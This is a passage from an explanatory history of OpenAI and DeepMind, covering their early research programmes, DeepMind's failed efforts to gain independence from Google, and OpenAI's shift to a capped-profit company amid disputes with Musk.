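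OpenAI's mission seems to have let it hire some people for much less than the highest offer they could get, but only once the pay was good by ordinary standards. Its offer of $300,000 in early 2016, including the bonus, was at the bottom of the range that Metz gives for specialists with little or no industry experience at large technology companies. Money also influenced the most committed people. In September 2017 Brockman and Sutskever admitted to Musk and Altman that they had let the prospect of a financial return drive their decisions in talks about turning OpenAI into a company.

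### DeepMind's programme

DeepMind's first office was the attic of a terraced house on Russell Square, across the road from University College London. Hassabis wanted to combine the researchers of a great university with the drive of a start-up. He set the research direction, and the company funded its researchers so that they didn't have to teach or apply for grants. Present and former employees told Hodson that Hassabis's research agenda was one of DeepMind's greatest strengths. Teams competed within that agenda, and an internal leaderboard ranked their programs by their performance in games and other simulated worlds.

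AlphaGo is the best example of what this arrangement made easier. The 2016 paper in *Nature* has 20 authors. It credits some with the search, some with training the networks and others with testing the program or managing the project, a division of labour more common in engineering than in academic computer science. Hassabis could also direct equipment to a project he believed in. By Sutskever's estimate, DeepMind normally allowed each researcher 50 graphics processors for exploratory work but rented 5,000 from Google Brain for AlphaGo. Sutskever was a competitor when he wrote this in 2017, but he had worked on AlphaGo while at Google, so he was probably better informed than most outsiders.

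A leaderboard works only for problems where programs can be scored, and competing teams had little reason to spend a year on a question that would not raise their rank. A Go program can be judged by whether it wins, but it might take decades to learn whether a program gave a government good advice on climate policy. Some researchers at DeepMind and Google told Hodson that DeepMind's focus on simulated environments made it hard to tackle such problems.

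By 2019 DeepMind had hundreds of researchers and offices in London, Paris and Alberta. It controlled publication more tightly than a university would, and researchers complained that they had to get through layers of internal approval before they could submit a paper to a journal or conference. DeepMind thought it had to be careful not to frighten the public about AGI, and it relied on well-timed announcements to show Google that it was worth its cost. A delay that helped the company might hurt the researcher, who needed published work to have a reputation outside it.

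### OpenAI's turn to large projects

OpenAI had no comparable programme in its first year. In 2016 Brockman told *The New Yorker* that its goal for the moment was "to do the best thing there is to do", and admitted that this was a little vague. Metz says OpenAI had 52 staff in 2016, while Brockman put the number at about 40 at the beginning of 2017. Metz's figure comes from a tax form that counts everyone employed at any time in the year, so it probably includes interns and people who had left. OpenAI had 55 staff by July 2017 and about 100 in early 2019. Growth was slower than the founders had hoped. Sutskever had planned for 120 people by January 2019, and Brockman later proposed 900 by the end of 2020.

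Engineers had unusually high standing at OpenAI. In most academic groups they support the scientists, but Brockman, an engineer, ran OpenAI alongside Sutskever. The 2016 filing lists Vicki Cheung, a research engineer, at $297,917, more than Schulman earned as a senior researcher. By 2019 the filings use one title, "technical staff", both for researchers such as Schulman and for Scott Gray, an engineer known for making code run fast on graphics processors. A shared title does not prove equal influence, but OpenAI had a practical reason to value engineers, because an experiment that runs on a thousand processor cores is useless if the software connecting them fails.

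OpenAI's founders also consulted their staff more than most executives do. In January 2018, members of the safety team objected to a proposal to raise money by selling a cryptocurrency. Altman planned to discuss it with everyone the next day. Musk had also refused to support the idea, and the founders dropped it within ten days. The previous autumn, however, Altman had complained that Brockman and Sutskever were distracting the team by telling them so much about the negotiations over the lab's future.

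Sutskever made the case for large projects in an update to Musk in June 2017. Until recently, he wrote, a lab with many processors could run more experiments than a university group but could not run each one much faster, so the university group could still compete. Researchers had since learned to make hundreds of processors work on one experiment. Sutskever estimated that 95 per cent of progress came from running big experiments quickly.

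In July 2017 OpenAI had 600 graphics processors, about 11 for each employee, compared with an estimated 50 for each researcher at DeepMind. If OpenAI's staff had worked separately, almost all of them would have been at a disadvantage. By pooling the processors, OpenAI could attempt projects that few universities could. Large projects could also attract publicity and help with recruitment. In February 2016 Musk had asked for a result within six to nine months that would make "key talent around the world" take notice.

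### Dota 2 and the robot hand

OpenAI started with the one-against-one version of the video game Dota 2. On 12 June 2017 Sutskever promised to master it within a month. By 12 July the program had beaten OpenAI's best test player, who ranked in the top 30 in North America, but opponents could still defeat it with strange tactics. A week later Sutskever reported that these no longer worked. In August the program beat a well-known professional on stage at the game's world championship. Amateurs soon found other strange tactics that beat it.

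The team then moved on to the full game, with five players a side. In April 2018 Altman reported that the program was improving so quickly that some staff worried AGI might arrive sooner than they had thought. That August it lost to professional teams. In December he planned one last contest on an unrestricted game, after which OpenAI would consider this type of learning finished. The program beat the world champions in April 2019, but the game still had restrictions.

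Sutskever promised results on a robot hand as well. In June 2017 he gave the team six months to make the hand spin a pen, rotate two balls in its palm or solve a Rubik's cube. The team intended to use hindsight experience replay, a method that treats a failed attempt as a successful attempt at something else. A robot that pushes a block to the wrong corner of a table, for example, still learns how to get a block to that corner. By 20 July the hand had solved the cube in simulation, and Sutskever expected the physical hand to do so in September.

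OpenAI's robotics team did not get a robot hand to solve a Rubik's Cube until October 2019. The team trained the hand's control system in simulation. A simulated hand differs from a real one in friction, weight and many small ways, so the team varied these properties at random during training until the system could handle the real hand as one more variation. The hand solved the hardest scrambles in only 20 per cent of attempts, and an ordinary program worked out which faces to turn. OpenAI had closed its robotics team by 2021.

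Dota was the more successful project, and it shows the advantages of the large-project approach most clearly. The team had one opponent to beat by a set date, and nobody had to stop to turn part of the work into a paper. The robotics team later replaced its original method with Dota's training software and learning algorithm. But because a single training run lasted ten months, the Dota team could not easily try a different design, and the run left other people with fewer processors for their own ideas.

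### Papers and smaller projects

In January 2018 Karpathy sent Musk a count of the papers each institution had submitted to ICLR, a leading conference on deep learning. Google had submitted 83, and the top universities 20 to 30 each. Musk concluded that OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google". Brockman answered, "We don't encourage paper writing", and said that OpenAI therefore did not try to maximise acceptances.

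He preferred to count working demonstrations. By his count there had been two major ones in five years, DeepMind's AlphaZero and OpenAI's one-on-one Dota program. He also listed eight advances that he called breakthroughs in capabilities. None had come from OpenAI, although people who later worked there had contributed to four.

Brockman did not mean that OpenAI had stopped publishing. In July 2017 it had released proximal policy optimisation, the learning algorithm behind the Dota program, and Sutskever told Musk that DeepMind had used a version of it to teach simulated figures to run and jump. But papers came after the project, and the full account of the Dota work appeared in December 2019, eight months after the match against the champions. The delay suited a team with one goal, but in the meantime outsiders had little to check and junior members had little to show another employer. The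 paper lists its authors alphabetically, which fits OpenAI's wish to treat engineers and researchers alike, and a separate section names the main contributors to each part of the work.

The language models that made OpenAI famous began outside its large projects. Sutskever's updates to Musk in the summer of 2017 covered Dota, robots and self-play at length but barely mentioned language. In January 2018 Brockman still described self-play as OpenAI's credible path to AGI. The first GPT paper, published that June, had four authors. By December Altman was reporting fast progress on language and hoped to have a good dialogue bot the following year.

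## How did DeepMind's founders try to keep control of what they built?

DeepMind's founders spent about eight years trying to make sure that Google could not decide alone what to do with an artificial general intelligence. They first obtained a contract and an ethics board, then asked for a governing board with independent members, and finally tried to turn DeepMind into a company without shareholders. Google had owned DeepMind since January 2014, so each change needed its approval. The ethics board seems to have met once, and Google ended the talks about the other proposals in April 2021.

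The negotiations were private, and two of the main accounts disagree about how strong the founders' position was. Hal Hodson wrote in 2019, while the talks were still going on, and relied mostly on anonymous sources. Mallaby wrote after the talks had failed and interviewed Demis Hassabis at length.

### The agreement behind the sale

Hodson reported that Google and DeepMind signed a contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement in the year before the sale. A person familiar with the deal told him that the agreement stopped Google from unilaterally taking control of DeepMind's intellectual property. Under the agreement, an Ethics Board would have sole control of any AGI DeepMind built, whenever that happened.

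If DeepMind had built an AGI, Google would have needed the board's permission to put it into a product. But somebody would first have had to decide that the system was an AGI, and definitions of the term differ. If Google had called it an ordinary product, the board would have had no power until the founders won the argument over what it was. The promise also covered only a finished AGI, and Google would make many important decisions before then, such as which customers to serve.

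Hassabis told the journalist Steven Levy in 2015 that Google had agreed, as part of the sale, not to use DeepMind's technology for military or intelligence purposes.

Google never published the names of the board's members. Hodson heard that all three founders were on it, which would have made it more a way for them to keep a say than an outside check on them. They had no such say under company law, which gives directors the power to run a British company. DeepMind Technologies' *Audited Financial Statements* for 2015 list three directors, none of them a founder, and Companies House's *Company Overview for DEEPMIND TECHNOLOGIES LIMITED* gives a Google address in New York for one of them, Kenneth Yi. Hassabis therefore ran DeepMind only because Google let him. This is normal for a subsidiary, but it meant that the founders' protection had to come from the contract.

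### One meeting at SpaceX

The board met only once, in August 2015, at the headquarters of Elon Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, near Los Angeles. *Ego, Fear and Money* (2023), a *New York Times* article by Cade Metz and three colleagues, describes the meeting. Mustafa Suleyman gave a presentation called "The Pitchforkers Are Coming", warning that people who lost their jobs to AI would blame Google, and that Google would have to share its wealth with them. Larry Page thought such worries were overblown.

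Musk, the host, had invested in DeepMind and worried about AI, so he must have seemed a natural overseer, but in June he had agreed to Sam Altman's plan for a rival laboratory. Reid Hoffman, the LinkedIn co-founder, also attended, and that December OpenAI named both men among its donors. DeepMind needed overseers who understood AI, could stand up to Google and had no stake in a competitor. In 2015 very few people met all three conditions, and some of those who did would soon have a stake in a competitor.

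Hugh Langley and Martin Coulter gave a different account in *Inside DeepMind's secret plot to break away from Google*, a 2021 Business Insider article. A former employee told them that the ethics board had never existed or met. The employee may not have known about the SpaceX meeting, or may not have considered the group a board after a single discussion that produced no decisions.

Hodson and Mallaby also conflict most clearly here. Hodson's source said in 2019 that the Ethics Board gave DeepMind solid legal backing for keeping control of its most dangerous technology and was not a cosmetic concession. Mallaby writes that oversight had broken down after the SpaceX meeting and that the founders had been looking for a replacement ever since. Both could be right about the contract, which may have stayed in force after the board stopped meeting, but a power that only the board could use would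 then have given DeepMind little protection.

Each writer's sources also had reasons to slant their accounts. In 2019, people close to DeepMind could strengthen its position by telling a reporter that it had a binding contract. By 2026, Hassabis had reason to show that he had tried hard to restrain Google. Mallaby is more believable on whether the board worked, because the *New York Times* had already reported that the board met only once, and because founders with a strong contract are unlikely to have spent years asking for something else. Hodson's article remains the better source for the contract's terms.

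### Who needed whom

DeepMind could not cover its own costs. It lost £281.9 million before tax in 2017, when it had about 700 employees, according to Business Insider's *Google's cutting edge artificial intelligence unit is costing millions*. The table gives the results after tax, except for 2016.

| Year | Revenue (£ million) | Profit or loss (£ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 40 | −127 (before tax) |
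| 2017 | 54 | −302 |
| 2018 | 103 | −470 |
| 2019 | 266 | −477 |
| 2020 | 826 | +44 |

All or nearly all of DeepMind's revenue came from other parts of the group, which paid it for research and for work such as cooling Google's data centres more cheaply. Quartz's *This is how much Google is spending on cutting edge AI research* reports that in 2016 DeepMind earned £40.2 million from the group and paid back a service fee of £41.1 million, which covered its buildings and the running of its computers. Google could therefore change DeepMind's losses by changing what it paid. This makes the 2020 profit poor evidence that DeepMind could support itself, and the earlier losses a poor measure of what its research was worth to Google.

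But DeepMind did need the cash. At the end of 2018 it owed £1.04 billion due within a year, including an £883 million loan from its owner (Lanxon, 2019, *Alphabet's DeepMind Takes on Billion-Dollar Debt and Loses $572 Million*). Google waived a £1.1 billion loan the following year (Thomson, 2020, *Google Waives $1.5 Billion DeepMind Loan as AI Costs Mount*). That was nearly as much as DeepMind lost from 2017 to 2019.

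DeepMind Technologies' directors could treat the company as solvent only because Google promised in writing to support it for at least another twelve months. They relied on this promise in the accounts for 2017 and still did in those for 2024. The laboratory expected to need decades to reach its goal, but its funding was guaranteed for only about a year at a time.

Google owned DeepMind's programs and computers, but it could not stop researchers from resigning, and many of them were more loyal to Hassabis than to Google. If Hassabis had left with his best staff, Google would have kept the code for AlphaGo but lost most of the people who could build its successor. The founders could therefore threaten to leave, and Google could weaken that threat by paying people to stay. Metz and his colleagues report that when the founders and their staff tried to break away in 2017, Google raised their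 salaries and share awards.

### Project Mario

The founders' plan for a new board had the code name Project Mario. In Mallaby's account, they proposed three members from DeepMind, three from Alphabet and three independents. Alphabet was the holding company that Google's founders had created in 2015 to own Google and their other businesses. The plan needed Alphabet's approval, and by approving it Alphabet would have given up the power to settle disputes with DeepMind by itself.

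How much power Alphabet gave up would depend on the voting rule. Suppose Alphabet wanted to sell one of DeepMind's systems to an arms manufacturer and DeepMind's three members objected. The table shows how many independents they would need on their side, and their chance of getting them if each independent was equally likely to vote either way.

| Votes needed to approve the sale | Independents DeepMind needs to block it | Chance of blocking it |
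|---|---|---|
| 5 of 9 | 2 | 50% |
| 6 of 9 | 1 | 87.5% |
| 7 of 9 | none | 100% |

With a simple majority, the independents would decide every dispute between the two companies. If they shared the founders' worries and each had a 70 per cent chance of voting with DeepMind, its chance of blocking the sale would rise to 78 per cent. But these figures hold only if the independents decided separately, and three people whom Alphabet had picked might vote together. Who chose the independents would therefore have mattered as much as the voting rule. The choice could also be contentious. In 2019, Google announced an outside council on AI ethics and dissolved it about a week later, after employees protested against one of the members.

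A high threshold would also have made it harder for DeepMind to get approval for what it wanted. If seven votes were needed, DeepMind's three members could have blocked a release or a contract such as the arms sale, but Alphabet's three could just as easily have blocked DeepMind's request for more processors.

The board might therefore have stopped Alphabet from misusing a finished system, but it could not have made Alphabet pay for the next one. If Alphabet had lost a vote, it could have declined to renew its twelve-month promise of support, or given the processors to Google Brain. The board also could not have stopped Google from hiring DeepMind's researchers for its own teams.

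Alphabet might also have been able to replace the board. CompTrack's *DEEPMIND TECHNOLOGIES LIMITED*, a copy of public company records, shows that DeepMind's controlling owner has the right to appoint and remove directors. British law lets shareholders remove a director by a simple majority, even if they have agreed otherwise with that director. The founders could have written protections into the company's constitution or a contract, but they would have had to enforce those protections in court against the company that paid their salaries.

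The fate of DeepMind's health business suggests how such a board might have fared. In 2016 DeepMind appointed a panel of unpaid outsiders to examine its work with British hospitals. The panel published critical reports, but it had no power over who owned the business. In November 2018 Google announced that it would take over DeepMind's health team and its main product, Streams, an app that warned doctors about patients at risk of kidney failure. The panel was wound up because the work it oversaw was moving to Google. Hodson's sources said the takeover came with little notice and caused resentment and anger at DeepMind. The nine-member board would have had votes, which the panel lacked, but Alphabet might still have bypassed it by moving the work to another company.

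### A company without shareholders

The founders' most ambitious plan was to separate DeepMind from Google and make it a "global interest company". In June 2017 they took the staff to a resort at Aviemore, in the Scottish Highlands, and announced the plan. Langley and Coulter explain that the term was not a legal category. The founders chose it to express their belief that DeepMind's technology would affect the whole world.

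In the later talks DeepMind asked to become a company limited by guarantee, a British form that charities often use. Such a company has members instead of shareholders, so there are no shares for another company to buy. Each member promises a small sum, often £1, towards the company's debts if it fails. Alphabet would have lost the power to remove the directors by voting its shares, which was the main weakness of a board inside an Alphabet subsidiary.

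According to Langley and Coulter, Alphabet would have kept funding DeepMind's research in return for an exclusive licence to its technology. Alphabet would have had to accept limits, including a ban on using the technology for weapons or surveillance. A review board of Google executives, DeepMind executives and outsiders would have overseen the arrangement. One person who had seen a list of candidates said DeepMind wanted to approach Barack Obama.

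An exclusive licence would have let Alphabet keep most of the commercial value, so the plan was less one-sided than it sounds. But Alphabet would have been paying hundreds of millions of pounds a year to a company it could not control, and relying on a contract for access to the results. DeepMind, even without shareholders, would still have had to listen to Alphabet, its only customer and its only source of money and computers.

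Mallaby reports that Reid Hoffman, a billionaire, was willing to put up money for a separation, which would have made the founders less dependent on Google. His offer made their threat to leave more believable, but they stayed. His money could not have replaced Google's for long. DeepMind Technologies reported £568 million (about $690 million) of administrative expenses for 2018, so even $1 billion would have lasted less than a year and a half. An independent DeepMind would also have lost its revenue from the Alphabet group. Hoffman could not have bought DeepMind unless Alphabet agreed to sell it. Without that agreement, he could have funded a new laboratory, but Google would have kept DeepMind's name, programs and patents.

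Langley and Coulter report that DeepMind registered two new companies in 2019, including a holding company, and that two people involved said the purpose was to prepare for a separation from Google. DeepMind Holdings took over DeepMind's shares in November. But on 31 October, as part of a wider reorganisation, DeepMind had transferred its intellectual property to another company in the group, which its accounts do not name. The accounts gave the property no value, but companies do not usually record a value for research they did themselves. If the recipient was going to stay with Google, an independent DeepMind would have needed a licence to use its own inventions. The transfer may have been a tax measure unrelated to the talks, but it left the founders with less to take with them if they separated.

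Suleyman's departure also weakened them. He went on leave from DeepMind in August 2019 and took a job at Google in December. That month Page, who had been sympathetic to DeepMind from the start, stepped down as Alphabet's chief executive. Sundar Pichai, who already ran Google, replaced him.

### The end of the talks

DeepMind told its staff in late April 2021 that Google had called off the negotiations, Parmy Olson (2021) reported in the *Wall Street Journal* article *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent*. The founders had argued that a single company should not control the kind of powerful AI they were trying to build. Google replied that independence made no sense after it had spent so much on DeepMind. Singh (2021) writes in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* that the founders had also suggested a partial spin-out, so Google seems to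 have refused the milder options too.

Under Project Mario, Alphabet would have had three of nine votes. That plan was replaced by an ethics board, which Hassabis told staff on a video call would review DeepMind's research and its uses and would consist mostly of senior Google executives.

The founders' timing may have made this outcome more likely. In November 2020 the accuracy of AlphaFold's predictions of protein shapes astonished biologists. Such success made DeepMind's researchers harder to replace, which should have strengthened the founders' position, but it also gave Google more reason to keep them. The founders would probably have had a better chance of getting a binding structure in 2013, when Google and Facebook were both trying to buy the company. DeepMind then had about £32 million in cash and was losing £6.6 million a year, so it could have refused to sell without such a structure.

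### The merger and Hassabis's new post

DeepMind operated largely independently until 2023, according to Sifted. On 20 April that year, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google merged it with Google Brain. Hassabis told staff that the change would speed up progress and help them build more capable systems "safely and responsibly" (Google DeepMind, 2023). He became chief executive of the combined unit, Google DeepMind, which gave him authority over the researchers who had been his main rivals inside the company. He had failed to get a separate structure for DeepMind. He now had more people and computers than ever, but he was also responsible for Gemini, the family of models that Google's products depended on.

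The promise about military use did not last. In February 2025 Google dropped its public commitment not to build AI for weapons or surveillance, and Hassabis and another executive signed the blog post explaining the change. In April 2026 Google made a deal that lets the US military use its technology, and several employees said publicly that they had resigned over it, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026). The nine-member board might have blocked a contract like this, but only if DeepMind's three members had objected first, and by 2025 Hassabis was defending the change in policy.

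On 5 August 2026 Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind and became its chairman, as Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) reported. He also became Alphabet's chief scientist. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who had worked on the Atari program in 2013, took over daily operations and the development of Gemini. His title is senior vice president, not chief executive, and he reports to Pichai, according to Fortune (2026). Hassabis told staff that he believed AGI was close. He planned to work on AGI strategy and scientific uses of AI, and to spend more time at Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug discovery company.

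Nolan (2026), in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, found that staff were unsure whether Hassabis had been promoted or demoted. The case for a demotion is that Gemini 3.5 Pro was months late and that he no longer runs the unit. He also gave up daily management after important researchers had left. In one week in June, Noam Shazeer, a co-leader of Gemini, left for OpenAI, and John Jumper, who had shared the Nobel Prize with Hassabis for AlphaFold, left for Anthropic. Google's dependence on such people had been the founders' best source of leverage, but researchers who leave one at a time for competitors don't make DeepMind more independent.

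Several engineers told Fortune they feared that the firewall between DeepMind and Google was breaking down and that power was moving from London to California (*Google's DeepMind is having an identity crisis*, 2026). A Google spokesperson disputed this, saying that DeepMind keeps its autonomy in research. Since the talks failed in 2021, that autonomy has depended on Google allowing it.

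## Why did OpenAI change from a nonprofit to a capped-profit company?

OpenAI set up a for-profit company in 2019 because its leaders had come to believe that AGI would need billions of dollars' worth of computers, which they did not expect donors to pay for. They also wanted to offer employees shares, as their competitors could. Investors in an ordinary company would have had a claim on all the profits from AGI, so OpenAI chose a capped-profit company, in which investors' returns stop at a fixed multiple of what they invested and the rest belongs to the nonprofit. Its leaders decided this only after the four founders had failed to agree on who should control a for-profit OpenAI. Elon Musk left during that dispute and sued OpenAI six years later.

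### The argument for more computers

In February 2016, Ilya Sutskever told Musk that large clusters of computers were worth having but mattered less than the ideas of top people. By June 2017, when he argued for large single experiments, he had changed his mind. He wrote that a laboratory now needed a cluster 10 to 100 times larger than before to compete.

He set out the full argument on 12 July in an email called "The business of building AGI", which *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* reproduces. He wrote that AI breakthroughs had consistently come from models that took seven to ten days to train. Researchers struggle to keep a longer experiment in their heads and improve it, and they use a bigger model if training takes less time. The number of processors therefore limits what a laboratory can discover. In ten days, 600 processors can do 6,000 processor-days of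 work, while 5,000 can do 50,000.

Sutskever compared computers to particle accelerators, arguing that cleverness can't help physicists whose accelerator is too small. He admitted that several key ideas were still missing, such as how a system that has learned to count could use that knowledge to learn multiplication, but he expected researchers to find them once they had enough hardware. This was the weakest step in the argument, because a laboratory could buy the machines and still not have the ideas. A firmer reason to buy hardware came in 2020, when OpenAI published its scaling laws.

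He wanted OpenAI to go from 600 graphics processors to 5,000 as soon as possible. The hardware would cost at most $12 million to buy and $5 million to $6 million to run for a year. Spending would then have to grow exponentially, though he thought AGI could be built with less than $10 billion of hardware.

| Forecast for July 2020 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Robotics "completely solved" | It was not. OpenAI's robot hand still failed most attempts at the hardest Rubik's Cube scrambles in 2019. |
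| AI solves a long-standing unproven theorem | Neural networks had not done so by 2020. |
| AI consistently wins programming competitions | DeepMind's AlphaCode was about as good as the average competitor in 2022. An OpenAI system solved all 12 problems at the university world finals in 2025. |
| Convincing chatbots, though none that passes the Turing test | This was nearly right. GPT-3 wrote fluent text in 2020, and ChatGPT followed in 2022. |

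Sutskever was generally right about the direction but too optimistic about the dates. He promised to "completely solve" adversarial examples, images altered slightly to fool a neural network, by the end of August 2017, and researchers have still not done so. He expected AI hardware to become ten times faster every year for four or five years, but Nvidia's leading chip for this work became only roughly eight times faster between 2017 and 2022. OpenAI would therefore need far more chips, and more money, to reach the computing power he had imagined.

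### What donors could pay

According to OpenAI (2025), a court filing that draws on tax records, the nonprofit received about $133.2 million in donations between 2016 and 2020, an average of about $27 million a year. At that rate, raising $10 billion would have taken about 375 years.

In September 2017 the founders disagreed about how much they could raise. Greg Brockman and Sutskever believed that a determined effort could bring in hundreds of millions of dollars, while Sam Altman was sure only of tens of millions. He said that Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy disliked the idea of a for-profit and might give more, perhaps $100 million, if OpenAI remained a nonprofit, but Karnofsky had made no firm promise.

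According to Brockman's notes from that November, which OpenAI published in 2026, OpenAI would need no more than $150 million for 2018. That was still more than all the donations it received in those five years. In the same notes, Musk tells Brockman that donors will "run to the hills" when they see the $10 billion figure. By January 2018, Brockman reported some appetite for donations and a "very large appetite" for investments.

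OpenAI's founders turned to investors because they chose to make the laboratory large enough to keep up with Google. Donors might have kept a smaller one going. In December 2018 Altman told Musk that OpenAI had enough money for about two years even if it grew aggressively, though this may have included money from the company's first investors.

### Who would control the company

On 13 July 2017, the day after Sutskever's email, Brockman reported that Musk thought a nonprofit had been right at first but might not be any longer. Brockman and Sutskever agreed. They were also considering a merger with Cerebras, a start-up designing very large chips for AI. A week later Musk forwarded an article about China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 and called it perhaps "another reason to change course". Brockman replied that OpenAI should become a for-profit in 2018 and eventually a government project.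 When the Dota program beat a leading professional on 11 August, Musk called the victory "the triggering event".

Musk wanted 50 to 60 per cent of the shares, according to a message that OpenAI attributes to Shivon Zilis, a go-between for Musk and OpenAI, and that the email archive attributes to Brockman. Musk and Altman both wanted to be chief executive. Brockman was inclined to divide the shares equally. He and Sutskever would accept much smaller stakes and let Musk have nearly full control for two or three years if he gave the company five to ten hours a week, but they insisted on a guarantee that no one person would control AGI. When Zilis passed this on, Musk replied that it was "very annoying" and that they should go and start a company.

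In September Musk proposed a board on which he would appoint four members and the other three founders would hold three seats. This would give him control at first, but he said that would "change quickly" as the board grew to 12 or 16 members. On a board of 16, his four appointees would have a quarter of the votes.

Under Musk's proposal, all but one of the existing board members had to approve each new member, so any two could block an appointment. Musk's appointees could therefore have kept the board at seven members, where they had a majority. He wrote that a single board vote almost never decides anything important at a company with sensible directors. He may have been sincere about giving up control, but his proposal would have let him keep it if he changed his mind.

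On 15 September Musk's wealth manager registered a public benefit corporation for the purpose, called Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies, Inc. A public benefit corporation is an ordinary company with shareholders that also has a stated public purpose. OpenAI says Musk told the others that he deserved a majority of the shares, that he needed $80 billion for a city on Mars and that not having control had hurt him before. It also says he talked about his children controlling AGI. These claims come from OpenAI's own account of private conversations, which it published while fighting him in court.

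Five days later Sutskever sent Musk a letter from himself and Brockman with the subject "Honest Thoughts". They wrote that Musk's terms gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". He had said he did not want such control, but he had also insisted on being chief executive, a job he said he would hate. They reminded him that OpenAI existed to avoid an "AGI dictatorship", which all of them feared Demis Hassabis might create at DeepMind. It made no sense, they said, to build a company in which Musk could become the dictator.

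Musk had apparently argued that Brockman and Sutskever could protect themselves by threatening to resign. DeepMind's founders were relying on much the same threat against Google. Brockman and Sutskever answered that once a company was close to AGI, it would matter more than any of the people in it. They also had doubts about Altman, whose reasons for wanting to be chief executive kept changing. They asked him whether AGI was really his main motivation and how it fitted with his political goals.

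Nine minutes later Musk replied, "Guys, I've had enough," and told them to leave or to continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit. He said he would give no more money until they had firmly committed to stay. According to OpenAI, he had already withheld funding during the talks, and Reid Hoffman covered salaries and running costs. The next morning Altman wrote that he remained "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!"

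### The digital coin, Tesla and Musk's departure

In January 2018, the founders considered a cryptocurrency sale that they hoped would raise $10 billion. Zilis's notes suggest that buyers would in effect have been paying in advance for computing power. OpenAI says that Musk agreed to the plan in mid-January. By 31 January he opposed it, predicting "a massive loss of credibility", and the others dropped it.

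Musk preferred to put OpenAI inside Tesla. On the same day Andrej Karpathy, who by then worked at Tesla, emailed him an argument for doing so. Karpathy thought OpenAI could not compete with Google on its existing funds, and that by publishing its research it might be helping Google for free. He argued that if OpenAI helped Tesla build fully self-driving cars within two or three years, sales of the cars could pay for AGI research. Musk forwarded the email to Brockman and Sutskever, calling it "exactly right".

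OpenAI says the offer included an immediate budget of $1 billion. Tesla did become rich enough to pay for such a laboratory. Its market value passed $1 trillion in October 2021, although its cars still needed a driver. But the plan would have left Musk in charge, and Sutskever had already pointed out in his September letter that Tesla had a duty to make money for its shareholders. OpenAI's staff also did not want to work at Tesla.

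Musk left the board in February 2018. OpenAI said publicly that his departure would avoid a conflict of interest with Tesla's work on AI. By OpenAI's account, he told the staff at a farewell meeting that he supported their plan to raise billions of dollars but would pursue advanced AI at Tesla. That December he wrote that unless OpenAI changed dramatically, its chance of mattering compared with Google was "0%. Not 1%", and that it needed "billions per year immediately or forget it".

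### The Charter

In April 2018, while Altman was working out how to accept money from investors, OpenAI published a Charter of principles. Altman had sent Musk a draft a week earlier, and Musk replied, "Sounds fine."

The Charter begins with OpenAI's mission, to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. OpenAI would try to build AGI itself but would count the mission as fulfilled if its work helped someone else build it. The draft had defined AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable creative work. OpenAI removed "creative", so a machine also has to do routine jobs to qualify.

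In the clause on broadly distributed benefits, OpenAI promises to use its influence over AGI for everyone's good and to avoid uses that harm humanity or "unduly concentrate power". It says its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". A fiduciary duty is a legal obligation to put somebody else's interests first, as a trustee does for a child. Because humanity cannot sue, this duty would bind OpenAI only if its board or a public official chose to enforce it. In the same clause, OpenAI says it will need substantial resources and promises to minimise conflicts of interest among its employees and backers.

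In the Charter's clause on long-term safety, OpenAI promises that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI first, it will stop competing with that project and start helping it. OpenAI would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project succeeds within two years.

If OpenAI judged in 2028 that a careful rival had a 60 per cent chance of building AGI by 2030, the promise would require OpenAI's researchers to give up their own attempt and help the rival test its system. OpenAI would have to estimate those odds from outside, and the rival would probably be keeping its best results secret. OpenAI would also decide for itself whether the rival was value-aligned. DeepMind was the project most likely to come first, but OpenAI's founders might well have refused to help it, because seven months earlier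 they had named its chief executive as a possible dictator.

The next clause, on technical leadership, is in tension with the previous one. OpenAI says it has to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" because policy work and arguments for safety alone would not give it enough influence. Its researchers would thus try to be first until they had to step aside. In the last clause, OpenAI promises to cooperate with other institutions. It also says it expects to publish less, a warning it acted on with GPT-2, and promises to share more of its work on safety and policy.

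The promise to stop competing was still in the Charter on OpenAI's website in August 2026. But OpenAI left it out of new principles published in April 2026, according to Index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version*.

### How the cap worked

OpenAI announced the new company, OpenAI LP, on 11 March 2019. It took on most of the staff, and the nonprofit's board controlled it. In a draft of the announcement that Altman had sent Musk five days earlier, OpenAI explained that it had needed to grow faster than planned, in both computing power and staff, and would have to raise "many billions of dollars". It had considered becoming an ordinary for-profit company but feared that this would mean giving up its mission.

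OpenAI's new structure included three protections for its mission. Investors and employees signed agreements that the company's duty to its Charter came before their returns, even if they lost everything. Only a minority of the board, at most three of its eight members, could own a stake in the company. Directors with a stake could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission, such as whether to pay out profits.

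OpenAI capped the first investors' returns at 100 times what they put in. A year earlier, Altman had been discussing a cap of 50 times. OpenAI expected to set lower caps in later rounds.

An investor who put $10 million into the first round would have her profits capped at $1 billion. If OpenAI built AGI and her share of its profits came to $5 billion, she would get $1 billion and the nonprofit would get the other $4 billion. If her share came to $500 million, 50 times her investment, she would keep all of it. The cap was therefore meant for a world in which AGI made OpenAI one of the richest companies in history. Altman told Musk that all the investors understood they "should never expect a profit", which suggests they saw the investment as a long shot.

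The nonprofit's power depended on its directors being willing to use it. In November 2023 they fired Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. Nearly all the company's staff threatened to move to Microsoft. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had voted against him left. The board had been legally free to dismiss him, but it could not run a laboratory without employees, many of whom owned stakes that might lose most of their value if the company collapsed.

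### Microsoft and the end of the cap

Microsoft invested $1 billion in the new company in July 2019, more than seven times the donations of the previous and following years combined. In September 2016 Microsoft had already offered OpenAI $60 million worth of computing for $10 million if OpenAI helped promote its cloud services. Musk replied that the terms made him "feel nauseous". Microsoft dropped the promotion requirement, and he accepted a version worth $50 million that either side could end at any time.

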